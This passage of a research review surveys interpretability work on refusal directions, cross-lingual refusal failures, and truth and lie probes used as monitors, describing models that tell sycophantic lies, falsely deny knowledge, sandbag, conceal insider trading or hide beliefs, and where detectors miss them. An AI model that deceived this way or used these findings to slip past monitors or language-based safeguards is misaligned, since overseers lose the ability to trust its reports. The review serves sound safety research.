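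The evidence for a single control over refusal is weaker than this suggests. At strength 100 the model refuses almost everything, so all directions that work at all look alike. At strength 60 the directions differ considerably. The model still answers about half of the harmless prompts when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, but none when steered along the one for crimes. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering. According to an appendix to the paper, the curves converge only at high strength. In Gemma, for unexplained reasons, the weakest steering gives refusal rates of 20–29% on harmless prompts, well below the supposed starting point of 50%. Comparing directions at one strength is therefore safer than comparing strengths.

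The researchers used SAEs to look for what the directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Of the top 1,000 features in each list, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The rest belonged to particular kinds of refusal, such as requests to transcribe audio. Steering with ten of the top features also made refusals more common, while random features had much weaker effects. A shared core seems likely, but the overlap probably exaggerates its size, because ten of the 11 kinds were compared with the same harmless prompts and a list of 1,000 has room for many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

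The directions might also differ because the prompts are about different subjects, though each kind of refusal covered many subjects. In a further test, a language model rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities while keeping their subject. Steering with the direction built from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings of this kind did not have this effect, so the test only partly separates a prompt's subject from the reason for refusing it.

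The necessity result also doesn't extend to all refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still declined many requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If the refusal direction represented the judgement that a request is harmful, a monitor could use it to find harmful requests, including those the model goes on to answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested this interpretation on harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

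Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, the instruction's activations were closer to those of other harmful instructions at the first position, but closer to those of other accepted instructions at the second. The first position therefore mainly reflects the content of the request, and the second mainly reflects the coming response. According to their conference slides, a harmfulness direction computed at the first position had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2.

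Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore designed a task in which they should produce different answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

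The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a vector that merely promoted refusal would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a word that a refusal direction would promote. The model's judgement could therefore have changed without changing its answer. The bomb example in the slides helps a little. The unsteered model correctly answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", whereas a vector that meant "harmful" would favour "Certainly". A reader of the forum post asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing at all, and was told that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

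For some prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A monitor that read the refusal direction would therefore tend to miss these prompts. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content.

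Harmfulness may not be one direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, and *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum report on an open model, found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues' finding is compatible with the varied refusal directions in Gemma, because the largest differences there were between safety refusals and refusals unrelated to safety.

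### From English to Tajik

Models often answer harmful requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether the refusal direction also works in 13 other languages, using translations of the original study's prompts. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B answered none of the harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the share it answered fell from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from German and Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

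The 2025 study attributes the models' lower refusal rates in some languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages. Its own figures do not fit this explanation well. On a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are, Llama-3.1-8B separated the prompts better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

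Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a better explanation. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten languages common on the web to 43.9% in six that are rare there, including Yoruba, Khmer and Swahili. A direction computed from the ten common languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested. But prompts in the rare languages scored lower overall, so harmful prompts could score above harmless ones in the same language and still fall below the level at which the model refuses.

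A mapping's direction can therefore carry over to a new language even when its threshold does not. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. With 32 of each, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to control when the direction was strengthened or weakened. In the rare languages, this widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. They call their vector a harmfulness direction, although they computed it at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The result therefore shows that something useful carries over to these languages, but it is not clear whether it represents harmfulness or refusal.

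Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The relative reduction was smaller in Bashkir and Tajik, perhaps partly because too little of the direction was added, since Aziz and colleagues found that rarer languages need more.

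The reverse test gave different results. Ivanova computed a direction from each of the three new languages and measured how much refusals depended on it. The Belarusian direction mattered almost as much as the English one in most languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect even in their own languages, and Ivanova concludes that they fail on every language tested. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because the reported rates imply that about 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English depended on the Tajik direction. The tests within Bashkir and Tajik are also imprecise, because the model refused only about a tenth of harmful requests in those languages to begin with.

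That low rate probably explains much of the asymmetry. If a model seldom refuses in a language, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts will contain little related to refusal. The layer also matters. Ivanova took the directions at layer 30, where the cosine between the Bashkir and English ones was about −0.01, but the Bashkir signal aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations through knowledge of related languages and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

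### A lever and a mechanism

Even for harmful requests in English, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each direction in a set controls refusal, and so does any mixture of them in positive proportions. These mixtures form a cone in activation space, which contains infinitely many refusal directions.

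Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can combine them, so that changing one alters how strongly the other appears in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected throughout the model. Several refusal directions passed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning.

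Adding the refusal direction is enough to make a model refuse, but this doesn't show why the model normally refuses. It might do so because it detects harm, because it detects that it lacks an ability, or because it fails to understand the question. Someone who wants to block a response may not need to know which of these is the cause, but it matters for predicting which requests a model will refuse, because each depends on different features of the request.

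For harmful requests, the direction worked across subjects and in languages where the model already refuses reliably, but rarer languages needed a new threshold or stronger steering. It worked less well for refusals made for other reasons, which have their own directions. The evidence on further training is about the related concept of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions, so the same signal was then followed by compliance instead of refusal. Arditi and colleagues' method worked in all 13 models they tried, but they computed a new vector for each, so their result doesn't show whether one model's vector works in another.

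## Probes for truth and lies

Zhao and colleagues had to separate a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. Lie detection similarly requires separating lies from mistakes. A model lies only if it asserts something it believes to be false, so a model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the right one has made a mistake. Researchers usually take a model's belief to be whatever it says consistently when it has no reason to lie.

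### Building a truth probe and a lie probe

Researchers train truth probes on statements that are clearly true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" through Llama 2 models. They recorded the residual stream at the closing full stop, where activation patching had shown an effect on whether the model later outputs TRUE or FALSE. The truth direction is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the weights that best separate the two groups. These weights may classify just as well but point away from the direction that represents truth, because they also compensate for interference from other features.

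A lie probe is trained on a model's replies instead of on statements, and whether a reply is labelled a lie depends on what the model believes. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. To collect lies, researchers instruct a model to deceive, give it a role or an incentive that calls for deception, or fine-tune it to lie. Most lie probes use the activations over the reply itself. The probe in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) instead uses the activations at the model's answer when it is asked afterwards whether it lied.

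Researchers also apply truth probes directly to a model's own replies. This works only if the model represents its own lies in the same way as false sentences that it reads. (Whether a model's answer to a question is correct is a separate property, which belongs with the evidence on carrying directions between models.)

### Negation and the two-dimensional fix

In the larger Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over well between subjects. Probes trained on statements comparing two numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. The probes' directions also influenced the model's verdicts. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a difference-of-means direction built from statements about cities moved the verdict on false vocabulary statements 77% of the way to the verdict on true ones, compared with 13% for a direction found by logistic regression.

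A direction that separated likely from unlikely text, regardless of truth, reached 70%, so the steering result is weak evidence that the model was responding to truth in particular. The classification results are better evidence, because the likelihood probe did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely.

Levinstein and Herrmann had objected in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". They also doubted that such probes could distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

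$$x \approx \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction along which negation reverses the sign. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated one scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate $t_G$. The resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

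Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that how general a truth direction looks also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two directions accounted for similar shares of the truth-related variation. The general direction dominated in later layers, so the two-dimensional structure seems to be a passing stage in the model's computation.

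The probes transferred less well when statements took more steps to check. One task used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on it. The probe for shorter lists therefore missed a truth signal that could be read from the longer ones, though the longer sentences may explain part of the drop. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

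Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why models might develop a truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model can predict text better by detecting whether the text so far is true. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This would explain a signal shared across subjects, but it does not show whether a model uses the same signal for its own lies.

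### The truthfulness spectrum

By 2026, some researchers had found truth directions that worked widely, while others had found directions that were nearly perpendicular from task to task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both findings are right. On their view, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains and some that work in only one. They tested this with five types of truth:

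- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils;
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor;
- ethical, where descriptions of decent behaviour count as true.

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the expectation-inverted set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defied the request and counted as the lie. They also used existing tests of insider trading, role-played lying and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

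The main experiment trained a probe on each dataset, using activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it on the others. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five truth types worked well on one another's datasets and on most of the existing tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types.

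The 0.28 arises partly from how a lie is defined. The "honest" examples in the expectation-inverted set are false sentences, so a probe that detects literal truth there learns it with the sign reversed. Reversing the score gives 0.72. The sycophancy result is a more serious problem for using probes as monitors, because those lies contradict the model's own earlier answers.

A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. But the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie in the test, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. Its direction may also be a sum of several specialised directions, as they acknowledge.

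Their erasure experiment supports the idea of a spectrum more directly. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the procedure. The first five directions each had high accuracy across all domains. After the researchers removed these and others shared by several domains, probes trained on one domain still worked in that domain but were close to chance in the others.

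They also compared the directions of probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a modified cosine, in which $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This formula accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works on that data, any probe with similar scores will work too, so the close fit explains little. The formula also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, which a monitor for unknown kinds of lies would not have.

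Post-training seems to move models' representations of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison does not show that the change in representations causes the sycophancy, and even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

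### A perfect score from a shared template

A lie probe can score highly across subjects by detecting something else the lies have in common. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored 1.000 on the other two. But every lie followed a prompt proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question.

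A rule could ignore the answer and output 1 if the prompt mentions a fiction game and 0 if it does not. In geography, science and history, it would give every lie a 1 and every honest answer a 0, so its AUROC would be 1 in each subject. As Nyoma recognises, this rule would therefore produce all six perfect transfer scores without using any information about whether the answer is true.

Nyoma then trained the probe on either the fiction game or a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and tested it on the other. The average score was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. Something other than the exact template seems to have carried over, but both games prompt the model to mislead, so the probe could still have been detecting that prompting.

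### Lies with and without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told when a scenario only gave it a reason to deceive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed ones (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

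That gap is small, but it widened when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified nearly all honest replies but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels made probes less likely to rely on features of one setting. Probes trained on instructed lies may also partly learn to detect the instruction, since it determined the label.

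The deception directions from the instructed and spontaneous settings partly overlapped, with cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the chance value of 0.01. But the instructed direction usually worked better for steering. On spontaneous prompts, it raised the average fabrication rating from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. The steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. As with invented entities in Gemma, knowing where a property was easiest to read gave little help in controlling it.

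### Eight detectors and fifteen personas

Role-play makes it harder to say what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even if the statement suits the character it is playing. They do so because a falsehood can harm the user however the model came to say it, although one could object that a model playing a character is acting rather than lying.

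The researchers gave three Llama and Gemma models 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 replies, half from the personas and half from the ordinary assistant. When each reply appears under its original prompt, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore also placed the persona's and the assistant's replies under the persona's prompt, so that only the replies differed.

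Three further tests give the false answer a property that often accompanies truth. In the likelihood test, examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes the false answer. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the false answer has them.

The table gives AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for the eight earlier probes, a chat version of one of them, and a new probe.

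| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
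| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

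All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, meaning they tended to rate an obedient false answer as more honest than a disobedient true one. The exception got the persona-belief test completely backwards. More data did not solve the problem, since the lowest compliance score came from the probe trained on paired replies drawn from a set of nearly 130,000 responses.

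The new probe was trained on simple statements about three topics, plus questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples, the true answer is improbable, and giving it would disobey the prompt. The probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training data to remove these confounds. Its score of 0.976 on personas is more informative, because its training data included none. But the "Did you lie?" probe also passed all three tests in Gemma 4, and it scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the persona's prompt. There are probably other confounds that nobody has identified.

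### Liars' Bench and denials of knowledge

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on lies with different subjects and motives. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Its seven datasets include lies told by models that conceal insider trading and by fine-tuned models that deny knowing the user's gender. The hardest dataset is the knowledge report, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

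A follow-up, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), varied the layer, the type of probe and the lies in the training data. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's knowledge reports, five kinds of probe, including one based on Bürger and colleagues' two dimensions, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested. A probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored about 0.95. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features worked about as well as ordinary activations.

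Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best results. Ying and colleagues' joint probe succeeded, but it had trained on every domain in the test, whereas this mixture came from one collection of conversations and so varied the type of lie more than the setting.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways, but Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that wording may explain much of the pattern. In Llama's version of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916, so a probe trained on this dataset could score highly without detecting lying. Scores also varied by layer in Llama, where probes trained by the standard recipe scored 0.109 at layer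 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the layer-40 probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer," so that wording could not distinguish them. They tested two directions that can be found without labelled lies. They found a persona direction by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the mean activations, much as others do for character traits. They found a knowledge direction using 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They added the same denials of knowledge after every question and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets.

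On these identical replies in Llama, the main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, while the knowledge direction scored 0.793. The table compares the two approaches across models. Its first column shows how far the persona direction outperformed probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The last column gives the score that 97.5% of random directions fell below.

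| Model | Persona direction's lead | Knowledge direction, matched denials | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.184 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | +0.094 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.175 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.106 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

The knowledge direction is more promising for detecting false denials, but this test does not establish what it detects. The lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction could be distinguishing them by subject. Gemma's test also had only 34 lies, which shared only their opening sentence. The persona direction's success may come partly from the characters' manner. When the researchers left out the knowledge report, the direction that transferred best in Llama, at 0.936, came from sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters, with no deceptive ones.

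None of these detectors is ready for use as a monitor. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies in any model. In an outside competition, the sum of the persona and knowledge directions would have placed 16th of 30.

### Missing truth or narrow training data

A probe may fail in a new setting because the model has no representation of truth that covers both the training setting and the new one, or because the model has one but the training data led the probe to something else. Jayabahu shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) that a below-chance score is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

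Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those prompts could be detecting either one. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for predicting each must add up to 1.

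On rival prompts, the probe scored 0.006 for the true bit, as if the model had hidden the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the game required. The true bit was still readable, since a probe trained on both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on the same test activations. But the prompt states the bit, so this probe may have read only a retained copy. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on that version reached 1.000 in later layers, but one trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282. The bit was readable in both versions, but the direction learned on one did not work reliably on the other.

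Retraining a probe in the setting where it failed can therefore show that information about truth is present, but not that the same direction carries it in other settings. Improving the training data and then testing the probe on a kind of lie it has never seen is more informative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the test set raised this to 0.850, or 0.915 with the knowledge report left out. In the persona results, adding examples where truth conflicts with obedience also greatly improved performance on new characters.

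These results suggest that narrow training data explains many failures on plain factual falsehoods, but they do not establish that one signal covers every lie. Cooney tested detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hide beliefs, after verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. All the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on lies that models were prompted to tell. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were legible in that reasoning. The drop alone does not show whether the activation probes lacked the right training data or these models represent their lies differently.

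A direction that works in every domain might also contribute little to the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most specialised directions strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and the general direction included variation related to sycophancy, which may explain the difference. Combining specialised signals could still help detect lies, but each new kind of lie might require another signal.

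Truth probes carried over well to new subjects and, with suitable training, to negated statements, although adding an instruction could change the truth direction. They were much less reliable on other tasks, especially multi-step checks, sycophancy and denials of knowledge. Post-training weakened the link between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies, and detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs. The methods often worked in several model families, but researchers usually fitted a new probe for each model. The persona method beat ordinary probes in Llama, Mistral and Gemma but failed in Qwen.

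## Steering vectors and directions for character traits

Besides lying, people ask about broader character traits, such as whether a model tends to flatter, manipulate or cut corners under pressure. A direction that tracked such a trait in every setting would come close to a general mapping from internal state to behavioural disposition. Researchers mostly test these directions by steering with them, so the evidence depends on how reliably steering works.

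### One vector, opposite effects

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects on prompts like those used to build the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts instead. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question $x_i$, they recorded the activation at the answer that shows the behaviour ($y_i^+$) and at the answer that does not ($y_i^-$), and averaged the differences:

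$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

They then added multiples of $v$, from −1.5 to 1.5, to the activations of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. At each strength they measured the propensity for the behaviour, which is the logit of the answer that shows it minus the logit of the other answer. If propensity falls as the multiple rises, the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to promote. This happened on some prompts for every behaviour, and on almost half the prompts in several sets.

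An average can hide such reversals. Suppose we add a vector for impatience while a model answers five questions that offer \$10 now or \$100 next week. A positive propensity means the model takes the \$10.

| Question | Propensity before | Propensity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
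| Average | −0.4 | 0.6 | +1.0 |

On average the vector makes the model more impatient, as intended. On questions 4 and 5, however, it makes the model wait for the \$100 when it would have taken the \$10 without steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports similar figures from real tests. The average effect was positive for every type of training prompt compared, but between 29% and 43% of answers moved in the wrong direction.

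Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, but the vector still worked better in some sets when that answer was A and in others when it was B. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions were generally easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering had a weaker effect on average when the instructions were added, and vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

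In an appendix, Tan and colleagues explain why a steering vector's success on familiar prompts is weak evidence of a general mapping. Any smooth function is approximately linear near a given point, so a vector that works near its training prompts shows only that the behaviour is roughly linear locally. A general mapping would require the same direction to keep its effect far from those prompts.

### Geometric signs of an unreliable vector

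In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) searched the activations from which vectors are computed for signs that could identify unreliable vectors before use. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the same sets of questions.

Directional agreement, the more intuitive of Braun's two measures, is how closely the activation differences from individual training questions align with the steering vector, which is their average. If two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosines are only 0.32. The second vector is a poor summary because most of what changes between the two answers differs from one question to the other. Behaviours with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. In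 the six sets hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to the vector.

Braun's other measure is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. After projecting them onto the vector, Braun computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' means and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ their variances. A large $d'$ means that the groups hardly overlap, and it also went with more reliable steering.

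Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but Tan and colleagues suggest that a set of questions grouped under one name may instead cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Either would produce low agreement. The measures also rank behaviours, not prompts, so they can show that a vector will often backfire, but not on which prompts.

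Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, examples or a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath found the same when comparing two extraction methods. A vector's success is therefore weak evidence that it is *the* direction for a trait.

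### Predicting where steering succeeds

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tries to determine whether a concept can be steered at all before anyone builds a vector for it. The method applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and measures how often the right answer gets the highest score. The concept's accessibility is the highest rate found at any layer.

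The paper tested this on 24 pairs of one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. Accessibility predicted the largest effect that steering could achieve, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The correlations were high partly because many concepts had an accessibility near zero and could hardly be steered. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Accessibility also clearly mispredicted some concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the distinction between even and odd numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering changed the probability of the target answer by less than one percentage point, because the vector did not point towards the word "odd".

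The paper also used a clustering algorithm to group the prompts on which steering failed, based on five measurements of each prompt. The shares are given as ranges across three families of concepts.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like | The paper's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Negative projection onto the steering vector | The model does not represent the concept for this prompt |
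| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Same as for successful prompts | The right word is often a close runner-up |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output | The layer is unstable, so a neighbouring one may work better |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Weak response to any change, and little sign of the concept | The model does not process the prompt as intended |

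The shares are rough because there are only three families and the ranges are wide. The second row matters most for prediction, because on up to about a third of the failed prompts, none of the paper's measurements would have given a warning.

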